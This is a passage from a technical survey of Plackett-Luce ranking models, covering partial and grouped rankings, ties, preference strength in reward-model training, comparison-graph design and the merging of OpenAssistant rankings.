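The model averages this probability over the possible values of k, weighted by the share of people with each value. It estimates the shares and the utilities together.

Suppose options A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half of the people can rank all four while the others answer at random. A random answer matches any given order with probability 1/24, or 0.042. Someone who can rank answers ABCD with probability 0.133 and DCBA with probability 0.010. A person who answers ABCD is therefore able to rank with probability 0.76, and one who answers DCBA with probability 0.19, so the model gives DCBA much less influence on the utilities.

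Fok and colleagues tested the method on 91 Dutch students who ranked six gaming platforms. *Customers' ranking inabilities in optimizing customer journeys* (Milanović, 2017), a thesis that Fok supervised, repeated the analysis and reproduced almost all the results. An estimated 23% of the students could not rank the platforms at all, 21% could only pick a favourite, and 43% could rank all six. Milanović also surveyed 122 people in 2017, with smartphones among the six platforms. Of these people, 32% could not rank the platforms at all, and only 2% could rank all six.

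The next table shows how much owning a platform adds to its estimated utility, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Students in the original survey | People surveyed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites only | 1.78 (0.39) | 1.87 (0.29) |
| Complete rankings, everyone assumed able | 0.96 (0.19) | 1.17 (0.14) |
| Complete rankings, ability inferred | 1.72 (0.37) | 4.02 (1.14) |

Treating everyone as able to rank cuts the estimated ownership effect by almost half in the original survey, and the small standard error makes this wrong estimate look precise. Inferring who is able to rank brings the estimate back close to the one from favourites alone, but the standard error is hardly smaller, so the lower ranks add little information about this coefficient. In the 2017 survey, inferring ability more than doubles the estimate from favourites and makes it much less precise. With samples this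 small, using only favourites seems safer.

It is also hard to tell which individuals can rank. When Milanović used hours of gaming to predict each student's ability, the most likely level had an average probability of only 0.44. In the original survey, the students the model classed as able to rank everything played 5.6 hours a week on average, while those it classed as unable to rank played almost none. But in 2017, the people classed as able to rank four platforms played slightly less than those classed as unable to rank any.

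A more basic difficulty is that an unusual ranking can come from unusual tastes. The person who answered DCBA may like D best and have ranked carefully. Castelein and colleagues therefore let utilities vary between people. In the survey of political goals, Fok and colleagues had found that 4% of people could not even pick a favourite, but that share fell to zero once tastes could vary.

Castelein and colleagues then let each person pass through several phases while ranking, including accurate, noisier and random ones, and possibly another accurate phase for the worst options. This model fitted the political rankings better than one with a separate noise level for each place, and it had five fewer parameters. By its estimates, about 61% of people were still in the first, accurate phase when they chose their fifth goal, and 24% when they chose their tenth. However, the model is more complicated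 to fit. The distribution of tastes alone had 135 parameters, and there was only one ranking per person, so Castelein and colleagues warn of overfitting.

### Whether the noise really grows

Yan and Yoo doubt that shrinking estimates show careless ranking. They simulated people who ranked every option with perfect consistency but whose noise did not follow the Gumbel distribution, and the estimates still shrank. In one simulation, each sample had 300 people ranking five options with normally distributed noise. Chapman and Staelin's test wrongly found inconsistent ranking in 73% of the samples, compared with 5% when the noise was Gumbel. Hausman and Ruud's model estimated the noise in the last choice at about 1.6 times that in the first, although the noise was the same in every choice.

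This happens because the Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail and a short lower tail. Under the Plackett-Luce model, noise therefore lifts mediocre options to the top more often than it drops good ones to the bottom. Normal noise does both equally often, so rankings with normal noise look more orderly at the top and more random at the bottom than the model predicts.

This could account for much of the pattern in the political survey. If utilities are nearly equal and the noise is normal, utility influences each choice in proportion to the gap between the expected score in that place and the average expected score in all lower places. For 16 scores with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 1.88 for first place and 0.48 for the choice between the last two. Hausman and Ruud's model would therefore estimate 3.9 times as much noise in the last choice as in the first, even if people ranked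 equally carefully throughout. Castelein and colleagues found 4.5 times as much. Yan and Yoo's simulations show that the effect is weaker when utilities differ more, as they do in this survey, so it probably does not explain the whole increase. Nair, Bhat and colleagues also criticise earlier ranking studies for relying on the rank-ordered logit.

A survey of American physicians shows that early and late ranks can imply different utilities even when the late ranks are not much noisier. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, asked 475 physicians to rank eight kinds of life support by how likely they would be to withdraw them. Using the 413 usable answers, they compared the utilities estimated from the first four ranks with those estimated from the later ones. The two sets differed far more than chance would explain. Much noisier later choices would have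 brought the later utilities much closer together, but the standard deviation of the utilities fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. Allison and Christakis also proved that differences between people can make early and late ranks disagree even if nobody's preferences change during the task.

An analyst who cannot identify why the lower ranks are less reliable may still do better with a short ranking. In Yan and Yoo's example with three options and normal noise, the best option is the favourite of 68.6% of people and the worst of 6.7%. Fitting only the favourites reproduces these shares as the sample grows, while fitting the complete rankings gives 66.7% and 9.3%. The favourites are more direct evidence of what people will buy. The lower ranks are more useful for predicting what they would buy if their favourite were unavailable.

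### Ranking comparisons by strength

Noise that varies between positions in a ranking is a problem because rankings measure utility only in units of noise. A single ranking of A over B over C does not show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, an equal chance of A or C is better than getting B for certain when B's utility is 0.3, but worse when it is 0.7.

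When many people answer the same question, the share who prefer A to B indicates the size of the utility gap between them. But most comparisons in the training data for reward models appear only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses other evidence of preference strength, such as how quickly a person answered, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger.

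Speed also depends on the person and the length of the text, so ResponseRank compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, for example among one labeler's answers. It uses only the order of the times. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B after 1.2 seconds and C to D after 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank treats the two comparisons as options in a ranking, with "A over B" first because it was faster. It then adds an imaginary last option, the anchor, whose value is fixed at zero.

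The value of each comparison is the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. If g1 = r(A) − r(B) and g2 = r(C) − r(D), the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking is

exp(g1) / [exp(g1) + exp(g2) + 1] × exp(g2) / [exp(g2) + 1]

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the weight of the anchor. With gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the observed order has probability 0.42, compared with 0.17 if the two comparisons are swapped. Training raises the probability of the observed order by making g1 larger than g2 and both larger than zero. Without the anchor, the model would learn which preference was stronger but not which answer was better, because adding the same number to both gaps would change nothing. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can combine data that has evidence of preference strength with data that doesn't.

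The method learns the relative sizes of the gaps, but the zero point and unit of utility remain arbitrary. It depends on a good measure of strength. If the order of the comparisons is random, training makes their gaps more equal, much as random lower ranks shrink utilities.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with known utilities and simulated response times. It matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% as much data and better recovered the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Shuffling the response times made the results clearly worse, which confirms that the times were informative. A rival method that assumed an exact formula linking response time to preference strength did worse than Bradley-Terry because the simulated labelers worked at different speeds.

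Real response times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a data set in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of answers from language models. ResponseRank performed poorly with response times, perhaps because the workers also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which obscured how long they took to decide. When it instead used the workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear, it scored 0.6 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, but that difference could be due to chance.

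Agreement among the four workers was the best measure of strength. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, and ResponseRank matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several judgements of each pair, so a developer who has only one would need to pay for more. A simpler method could fit the four votes directly, since a split of three to one already implies a utility gap of about 1.1. The Bradley-Terry baseline used no information about strength, so the comparison with it does not show how much ranking the pairs adds to this simpler method.

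Even with random strength rankings, ResponseRank did better than Bradley-Terry on MultiPref's own test questions when both were trained for three passes through the data. Part of the improvement on those questions therefore came from something other than strength information, apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. On RewardBench 2, only informative measures of strength helped.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents in four simulated control tasks, such as making a simulated body walk or merging into traffic. They took the strength of each preference from the true difference in reward, which a developer would not normally know. The agents generally did better with ResponseRank than with Bradley-Terry, but with five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues have not yet used ResponseRank to train a language model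 by reinforcement learning. The method discards ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

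## Clicks and star ratings: groups in order, with no order inside a group

Suppose a website recommends 20 films and a user clicks on three. The clicks put those three films above the other 17, but they don't show which of the three the user likes best or how the other 17 compare. Star ratings give more groups, with five-star films first, then four-star films, and so on. Both are grouped rankings, in which the groups are ordered but the options inside each group are not. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* that this describes real feedback better than a top-k ranking, because a website rarely learns the exact order of a user's favourites.

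Reading clicks this way assumes that the user saw all 20 films. Films the user never scrolled to were not in the choice set.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, little information is lost by not knowing the order of the three clicked films. If all 20 films have equal utilities, the clicks carry 2.836 units of Fisher information, and the order of the three would add only 0.006. The order adds so little because films that beat many others have all had large positive noise in their scores. If film A has twice the weight of every other film, it beats film B 67% of the time when the user sees only those two. But when A and B are the top two of 20, A comes first only 51% of the time. This depends on the long upper tail of the Gumbel distribution, and the order would be more informative with normal noise. Not knowing the order of the other 17 films loses much more information, since a full ranking would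 carry 16.4 units.

### Unknown order or a true tie

Summing over completions assumes that the user likes one of the three films best but did not say which. Representing a true tie requires a model that gives ties a positive probability.

The difference is clearest with two options. If A and B are the only options and a person gives no order, the sum over completions is 1 whatever their utilities, so the reply is no evidence about them. A true tie is evidence that the utilities are close. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe a model that Davidson published in 1970, in which the three possible outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

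A wins : B wins : tie = w(A) : w(B) : d × √(w(A) × w(B))

The constant d sets how common ties are. With d = 1 and weights of 4 for A and 1 for B, the chances of A winning, B winning and a tie are in the proportions 4 : 1 : 2, so the chance of a tie is 0.29. With equal weights it rises to 0.33. When the weights are 4 and 1, a tie pushes A's utility down by 0.21 and B's up by the same amount. When there is no tie, A wins four times in five, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

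In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, two items instead tie whenever their noisy scores are within a threshold of each other, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's dropped ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the odds of winning do not equal the ratio of the weights in this model, as they do in Davidson's. Dropping ties is therefore harmless under Davidson's model but exaggerates the gaps under Rao and Kupper's.

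A common shortcut counts a tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) mentions earlier work that did this for chatbot comparisons, where ties are frequent. If Davidson's model is correct, the shortcut makes the gaps too small. In the example with weights of 4 and 1, A would get 71% of the points, which implies odds of 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

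Firth and colleagues extend Davidson's model to larger choice sets by giving every possible tie for first place its own probability. Four options have 15 possible outcomes for first place, and 20 options have more than a million. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) warns that ties among more than four options may be impractical for this reason. For clicks, an unknown order is usually a more plausible reading than a tie, because a click doesn't let the user say which film is better.

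### From a factorial to one integral

As with a top-k ranking, there is no need to sum over the orders inside the lowest group. Inside a higher group, each order gives a different product of fractions, and the exact likelihood is the sum of these products over all orders. Three clicked films have six orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. With star ratings, the likelihood is a product of such sums, one for each group except the lowest.

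Ma and colleagues avoid the sum by going back to the noisy scores. One group ranks above another if its lowest score is higher than the other group's highest. For example, suppose A and B, with weights 4 and 3, rank above C and D, with weights 2 and 1. In the alarm analogy, A and B must both ring before either C or D does.

C and D together ring at a rate of 3 per hour, so the chance that neither has rung by time t is exp(−3t). By then, A has rung with probability 1 − exp(−4t) and B with probability 1 − exp(−3t). The alarms are independent, so the chance that both have rung is the product of the two. It remains to average this product over the time at which C or D first rings. If we write u for exp(−3t) at that time, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average is

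P(A and B above C and D) = ∫₀¹ (1 − u^(4/3)) × (1 − u^(3/3)) du = 1 − 3/7 − 3/6 + 3/10 = 0.371

This matches the earlier sum over the two orders of A and B. For any upper group and any lower group with total weight W, the formula is

P(upper group above lower group) = ∫₀¹ [product of (1 − u^(w(i)/W)) over every option i in the upper group] du

The upper group needs only one integral, whatever its size. A computer can divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow strips, calculate the product in each, and add up the areas. In the example, ten strips give 0.371. Ma and colleagues used 10,000, so an upper group of 20 requires calculating about 200,000 factors instead of summing over 2.4 billion billion orders. Larger groups need more strips for the same accuracy. For N options and a largest upper group of size S, Ma and colleagues calculate that the time to compute the likelihood and its slopes grows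 as N + S³, compared with N + S! for the direct sum. A million unclicked items add little work, because only their total weight enters the calculation.

### What the cheaper methods get wrong

Before this method, people with large groups could either split the ranking into pairs, with each upper option beating each lower one, or use Hino, Fujimoto and Murata's 2010 lower bound on the likelihood. The bound treats the upper group as independent draws with replacement. For A and B above C and D, the bound is 2 × 4/10 × 3/10 = 0.24, while the true likelihood is 0.371.

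Splitting into pairs and fitting the bound both give the wrong utilities. If many people each sort A, B, C and D into a top two and a bottom two, fitting the exact likelihood recovers the true odds of A over D, which are 4 to 1. Splitting into pairs gives about 4.9 to 1, for the same reason as in the "which is worst?" example, and the bound gives 3.1 to 1.

The bound also wrongly treats "no order given" almost as if it meant "equal". The exact likelihood never pushes down the utility of an option in the top group, but the bound does whenever that option has more than 1/k of the total weight, where k is the number of options in the group. If A's weight were 40 instead of 4, a reply that puts A in the top two would give A's utility a push of −0.74.

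Ma and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated rankings divided into four groups. The integral recovered the true weights best in every setting. The bound did worse than splitting into pairs when there were few items. With 100,000 items, one of the two pairwise methods ran out of memory.

They then trained small neural networks to choose each document's labels from a list of thousands. The correct labels for a document form the upper group, and all the others form the lower one. The table shows the percentage of each network's top five labels that were correct. RankNet and RankSVM are the pairwise methods.

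| Data set | Correct labels per document | Integral | Lower bound | RankNet | RankSVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious-1K | 19 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| Eurlex-4K | 5 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 52.6 | 51.0 |
| Wiki10-31K | 19 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 57.0 | 50.8 |
| Delicious-200K | 76 | 39.2 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 36.7 |

The integral beat the better pairwise method by 2 to 6 points on the three data sets with large upper groups, and did slightly worse on the one with about five labels per document. Ma and colleagues explain that splitting a small group into pairs loses little information. The results show that the method trains good rankers, but because these labels are not preferences, they don't show that it recovers what people value. Ma and colleagues mention that better regularisation had greatly improved networks trained with RankSVM and the lower bound, so more careful training might close some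 of the gap.

### Sampling completions for any partial order

The integral works only for ordered groups. If a person says only that A beats C and B beats D, the order of A and D is unknown, as is that of B and C, so no division into ordered groups matches the answer. *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) handles any partial order by filling in the missing order at random.

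Their method starts with a guess at the utilities. For each person, it samples a few completions of the partial order, with the probabilities that the current utilities imply. It then treats the samples as full rankings and refits the utilities with a fast algorithm for such rankings. The new utilities change the probabilities of the completions, so the method keeps repeating the sampling and refitting. If a person ranks A and B above C and D, and the current weights of A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the method draws ABCD 36% of the time, BACD 31%, ABDC 18% and BADC 15%.

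The difficult step is sampling completions without listing them all. Liu and colleagues' better sampler gives every option a noisy score, then redraws the scores one at a time from the Gumbel distribution, keeping each within the range consistent with the answer. A's new score must be higher than the current scores of C and D, but can be higher or lower than B's. After several rounds, sorting the options by score gives a completion.

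Liu and colleagues' other sampler builds a ranking by inserting one option at a time into a permitted position. Insertion alone gives the wrong probabilities. With weights 1, 2 and 3 and only the first option known to beat the third, it produces the order 2, 1, 3 two thirds of the time instead of one third. The sampler corrects this by rejecting some of the proposed rankings. They prove that the corrected sampler works for grouped rankings, but their bound on the number of steps is proportional to r^(n²), where r is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest and n is the number of options. For four options with weights from 1 to 4, that factor is 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion. They prove no such bound for the first sampler, but it was faster and slightly more accurate in their experiments.

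In those experiments, simulated people ranked ten options, and Liu and colleagues hid part of each ranking so that on average under 75% of the pairs had a known order. They reported that two sampled completions per person and five rounds of refitting were enough to bring the mean squared error to about 6% above that of a fit to the full rankings. The procedure can also fit mixtures of several types of people.

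Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with splitting into pairs. Splitting certainly takes less computation, since an analyst counts the pairs once, whereas sampling turned each person's answer into ten full rankings over the five rounds. But sampling uses all the pairs, while a consistent split of a partial order often has to discard most of them.

Ma and colleagues object that sampling does not directly supply the slopes needed to train a neural network. This seems fixable, because *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* proves that the slope for a partial order is the probability-weighted average of the slopes for its completions, so sampled completions can also provide an estimate of it.

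### Answers with the same mark

Grouped rankings are common when developers train language models. Reward models sometimes give two answers the same score, and pass/fail tests of code sort all the answers to a prompt into two groups. If only one answer passes, the exact likelihood is the winner-only formula.

The exact sum is quick to compute for the small sets of answers that developers usually sample. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* calculates it by working through subsets of the answers. With eight answers per prompt, this took at most 0.2 seconds longer per training update than computing the loss of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The added time was less than 0.1% of the update time with either eight or sixteen answers.

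The same work includes a comparison with pairs. Language models were trained to write short programs, each with three tests, and the experiment compared several ways of ordering the programs. The table shows the percentage of new problems on which a trained model's program passed every test, averaged over three training runs.

| Order given to the model | Loss | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
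|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups: all tests passed, or not | Exact likelihood | 39.9 | 66.4 |
| Groups by number of tests passed | Exact likelihood | 42.0 | 67.4 |
| Partial order by which tests passed | Exact likelihood | 44.7 | 67.9 |
| Partial order by which tests passed | All pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 |

In the partial order, one program ranks above another only if it passes all the same tests and at least one more. For the smaller model, the exact likelihood scored 5 points higher than all pairs on the same partial order. For the larger model, the difference was 1.7 points, and on a separate test of instruction following it was 0.3. The first and last rows also used lower learning rates than the middle two, so the ordering and the loss may not explain the whole difference.

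Recommendation systems built on language models have larger groups. In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) extend DPO to sets of liked items and other items. They consider the exact sum infeasible for even moderately large groups, so they train on a lower bound. Ma and colleagues had compared the same bound with the integral, but Zhu and colleagues did not use the integral as a baseline.

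Their experiments show how much a model can gain from whole groups. The next table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing liked items among the first five recommendations.

| Method | What it compares | Goodreads (books) | MovieLens (films) | Reddit (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One liked item and one other | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
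| S-DPO | One liked item and several others | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| LiPO | All pairs between the two groups | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | The two groups as wholes | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so the advantage over all pairs is clear for conversations but not for books. Keeping more levels of the star ratings also helped. On MovieLens, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.073 with four groups and 0.065 with two. A weakness of the film data is that the lower group includes randomly chosen films the user had not rated and may never have seen.

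*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) also uses whole groups, but with a weaker condition. It divides the answers to a prompt into those above and below the average reward, and maximises the probability that a single pick comes from the upper group. For A and B above C and D, this probability is 7/10, compared with 0.371 for the full statement, because A and B don't both have to beat the others. A model can make this probability high by favouring A alone. If A's weight is 40, B gets a push of only 0.005.

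DPO usually trains on only the best and worst answers. With grouped data, this means keeping one answer from each of two groups. If four of eight equally good answers pass a noisy test, the two groups together carry 3.22 units of Fisher information, while a single pair carries 0.5, about 16% of that. Choosing the pair at random does not remove the bias of splitting. In the example with A, B, C and D, random pairs from the two groups still favour A over D by 4.9 to 1.

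## Many people who each rank a few items

No viewer can rate every film on a large site. In the data for the Netflix prize contest, 480,189 users rated an average of 209 films each, out of 17,770. To put all the films on one scale, an analyst has to combine ratings from many users who rated different films. Hajek and colleagues use this example to introduce a general problem in which each of m people ranks about k of n items, and the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with one set of utilities. They ask how many rankings are needed to recover the utilities and which items each person should rank.

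### The comparison graph

Hajek and colleagues represent the data as a graph. Each item is a point, and a line joins two items if at least one person ranked both. A person who ranks k items adds 1/(k − 1) to the weight of each line between those items. The weights of an item's lines then add up to d, the number of people who ranked it.

Suppose 210 people each compare two of four films. The table shows four ways to assign the pairs. The last column gives the smallest possible sum of squared errors in the four utilities if the films are equally good and the estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average.

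| Who compares what | People per film | Spectral gap | Smallest total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 compare A with B, 105 compare C with D | 105 | 0 | infinite |
| 100 compare A with B, 10 compare B with C, 100 compare C with D | 100 to 110 | 9.5 | 0.46 |
| 70 compare A with B, 70 compare A with C, 70 compare A with D | 70 to 210 | 70 | 0.13 |
| 35 compare each of the six pairs | 105 | 140 | 0.09 |

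In the first row, nobody compares A or B with C or D. The pair A and B therefore has a separate zero point from the pair C and D, and the data cannot show which pair is better, no matter how many people rank the items within each pair. A ridge penalty would still produce an estimate, but only by giving both pairs the same average utility.

In the second row, ten people connect the two groups. The standard error of the gap between B and C stays at 0.63 no matter how many more people compare A with B.

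The spectral gap measures such weak links. It comes from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with the number of people per item on the diagonal and minus the line weights everywhere else. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is always zero, because adding the same number to every utility changes nothing. The second smallest, λ2, is the spectral gap. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, and small if only a few comparisons join two large parts. If everyone ranks k items, Hajek and colleagues' bound for unbiased estimators is

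total squared error ≥ (1/λ2 + 1/λ3 + … + 1/λn) / [1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k]

They also prove a bound for every estimator, biased or not, which depends only on how many people rank each item. With Gumbel noise, it is roughly

total squared error ≥ ½ × (1/d2 + 1/d3 + … + 1/dn)

where the items run from least to most often ranked and the sum leaves out the first. The proof imagines an oracle who reveals everyone's noisy scores. Such scores would put all the items on one scale without any comparisons, so this bound cannot detect a weak link. It lies between 0.014 and 0.017 for all four rows of the table.

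The second bound does increase when some items get far fewer rankings than others. If ten people rank each of 500 films and 1,000 people rank each of another 500, the bound is about 25 times as high as it would be if the same total were spread evenly. Rankings are usually uneven on sites where people choose what to watch.

### How many rankings are enough

The total number of item assignments is mk, the number of people times the number of items each one ranks. Hajek and colleagues show that mk must be at least of order n for any method to estimate the utilities reliably. They also show that order n log n is enough if each person gets a random subset. Random subsets rarely leave weak links, so the spectral gap is close to its largest possible order, mk/n. The average squared error per item under maximum likelihood is then at most a constant times

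n log n / (mk)

The two results differ by a factor of log n, which is 6.9 for 1,024 items. Some factor of this kind is unavoidable if the subsets are random and every item needs an estimate. With an average of three people ranking each item, about 51 of the 1,024 items appear in no ranking. The average has to reach 6.9 before the expected number of missing items falls to one.

The Netflix data contain about 100 million ratings, more than 500 times n log n. But viewers chose their own films, so the result for random subsets does not apply, and the estimates for rarely watched films can still be poor.

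The length of the rankings has a limited effect on precision. When mk is fixed and the utilities are equal, complete rankings are at most four times as precise as pairs, according to the formula for unbiased estimators. Hajek and colleagues found the same factor when they simulated rankings of 1,024 items and cut them into pairs. The factor rose to about six when the best item had a 98% chance of beating the worst.

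Splitting the rankings into pairs reaches the same rate, up to constants. Hajek and colleagues prove this both for all pairs, weighted by 1/(k − 1), and for random pairs that share no items, which are independent. Both kinds of split give the right odds under the Plackett-Luce model. The constants still matter in practice. At equal utilities, a ranking of nine items has 6.2 units of Fisher information. Using all 36 pairs retains 5.4 of those units, while using four pairs that share no items retains only 2.

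### Choosing which subsets to show

Someone who controls the questions can avoid weak links. One method is to put a common reference item in every subset, as Saha and Gopalan do in their ranking algorithm. The third row of the table uses this method, with A as the reference. It is much better than the second row, but the even design in the fourth row is better still.

The best design is harder to find when items share features. If a film's utility is a weighted sum of features such as genre and length, comparing two comedies also provides information about other comedies. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, choose subsets for this case with a D-optimal design, a standard tool for planning experiments. For each pair of items in a subset, let z be the difference between their feature vectors. The design sets how often to show each subset so as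 to maximise

log det V, where V = sum over subsets of [how often to show the subset × sum over its pairs of z zᵀ]

A larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible feature weights. In the four-film example, each film is its own feature. If one film's utility is fixed at zero, the determinants for the four rows are 0, 100,000, 343,000 and 686,000, so ranking the designs by determinant gives the same order as ranking them by error.

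The calculation is difficult because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 answers from 100. Thekumparampil and colleagues' algorithm, DopeWolfe, improves the design step by step. In the largest experiments, each step draws 100,000 random subsets, finds the one that would raise log det V fastest, and increases how often it is shown. A subset's score is the sum of the scores of its pairs, so the algorithm only needs to score 4,950 pairs at each step.

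Thekumparampil and colleagues tested DopeWolfe on three collections of questions with candidate answers. With simulated rankings of two or three answers at a time, it put fewer pairs in the wrong order than random subsets or two clustering methods did. They report that on one collection, Nectar, it reduced the number of rankings needed by about a factor of ten. These simulations favoured DopeWolfe because the true utilities were weighted sums of the same features that the design used. DopeWolfe also did better than random subsets on two collections with existing rankings of 100 answers. The responses in that test came from one fixed ranking without noise, so the result is weak evidence about people who answer inconsistently.

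DopeWolfe's design does not depend on the utilities, so a developer can compute it before collecting any answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, update the choice of pairs as labels arrive. They measure the information in a pair by

z zᵀ × p(1 − p)

where p is the current estimate of the probability that the first answer wins. The second factor is largest for evenly matched answers. Shen and colleagues compare it to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

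*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also recommends pairs with nearly equal rewards. But two nearly identical answers also have nearly equal rewards, and comparing them gives almost no information because z is close to zero. Suppose utility is a single feature times an unknown weight, and the true weight is 1. A comparison then gives 0.06 units of information about the weight at a utility gap of 0.5 and 0.09 at a gap of 6. It gives the most, 0.44 units, at a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

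Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on answers from three language models, using an existing reward model in place of human labelers. The rules based on this information measure gave the best and most stable results, and they worked better with small batches of labels and frequent retraining. The measure treats the last-layer features of the new reward model as fixed, although training keeps changing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that optimal designs often rely on such local approximations. It also describes methods that choose the labeler together with the comparison, since some labelers are more reliable than others. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead tracks an estimate of each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and uses both to pick two answers to each prompt for labeling.

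### Comparing answers to different prompts

In most preference data for language models, people compare only answers to the same prompt. The answers to each prompt form a separate piece of the comparison graph, and many pieces contain just two answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot arena with 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, N answers often come with only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate utility for each answer. A reward model can still learn from such data because it predicts utilities from features shared by answers to different prompts.

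Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, and argue that comparing answers across prompts should make labels more accurate. A language model's answers to one prompt are often about equally good. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more, because some prompts get better answers than others, and larger differences are easier to judge. In one of their examples, with normally distributed utilities, labelers pick the better of two answers to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If average quality varies as much between prompts as answers vary within one, this rises to 72.5% for answers to different prompts.

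They tested the idea with 40,000 simulated labels for each reward model, using answers from six language models. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to new prompts. Training on comparisons across prompts generally led to better picks. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the two were the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt were about as close in quality as the deliberately similar ones, so comparisons across prompts may well help with ordinary data. Shen and colleagues later found that, for each of their eight selection rules, comparing across prompts improved results in most cases.

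In both studies, however, an existing reward model supplied the labels. It scores every answer on one scale, so it can always choose between a tax answer and a poem. A person may have no clear basis for that choice, or may simply prefer one of the questions. If the reward model learned only from answers to the same prompt, its training data didn't determine how scores compare across prompts either. Settling whether the method works would require human labels.

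*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests whether current reward models give comparable scores across prompts. Comparability doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, but it does when selecting the best 30% of a large data set. The test used 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves gave 3.73. Selection by reward model scores gave between 3.20 and 3.33 across the six models tested.

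Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separate answers. This keeps the order of answers within each prompt but removes most of the information about differences between prompts. The average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell by at least 0.15 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss does not constrain how scores compare between prompts. Their original scores were therefore somewhat comparable between prompts, because the models had generalized from shared features.

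Training can strengthen this connection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without the goal of matching the average human rating for each prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this goal selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, but ordered answers within a prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Ratings of individual answers are thus another way to connect prompts, and they avoid awkward comparisons between a poem and a tax answer. However, labelers use rating scales differently, as OpenAI found in 2019.

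### Merging volunteers' rankings (OpenAssistant)

Several people can also rank the same small set. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public data set of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, built by more than 13,500 volunteers. Volunteers wrote prompts and replies, and others ranked the replies to each prompt. The published settings require three rankings per reply.

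Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one. The method accepts these results one at a time, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would create a cycle. Here it accepts all three, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. The team then trained the reward model on all the pairs in the merged ranking, with the same loss as InstructGPT.

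Merging discards the strength of the majorities. The reward model receives one label for "A over B" and one for "A over C", although the volunteers disagreed about the first and agreed about the second. Merging also exaggerates utility gaps. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, the true gap is 0.69, but a majority of three volunteers favours A 74% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.05. Merging can also produce a strict order from votes that favour no reply. If three volunteers answer ABC, BCA and CAB, each reply comes first, second and third once, but ranked pairs still puts one first. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the three separate rankings gives equal utilities.

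The data have other weaknesses. A few volunteers contributed a large share of the messages and rankings, so their preferences probably count for more. Volunteers also ranked replies written by people, whereas the reward models later scored text written by a language model. Reinforcement learning with these reward models improved some benchmark results but not others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between human and machine text partly explains why the gains were less consistent than OpenAI's.

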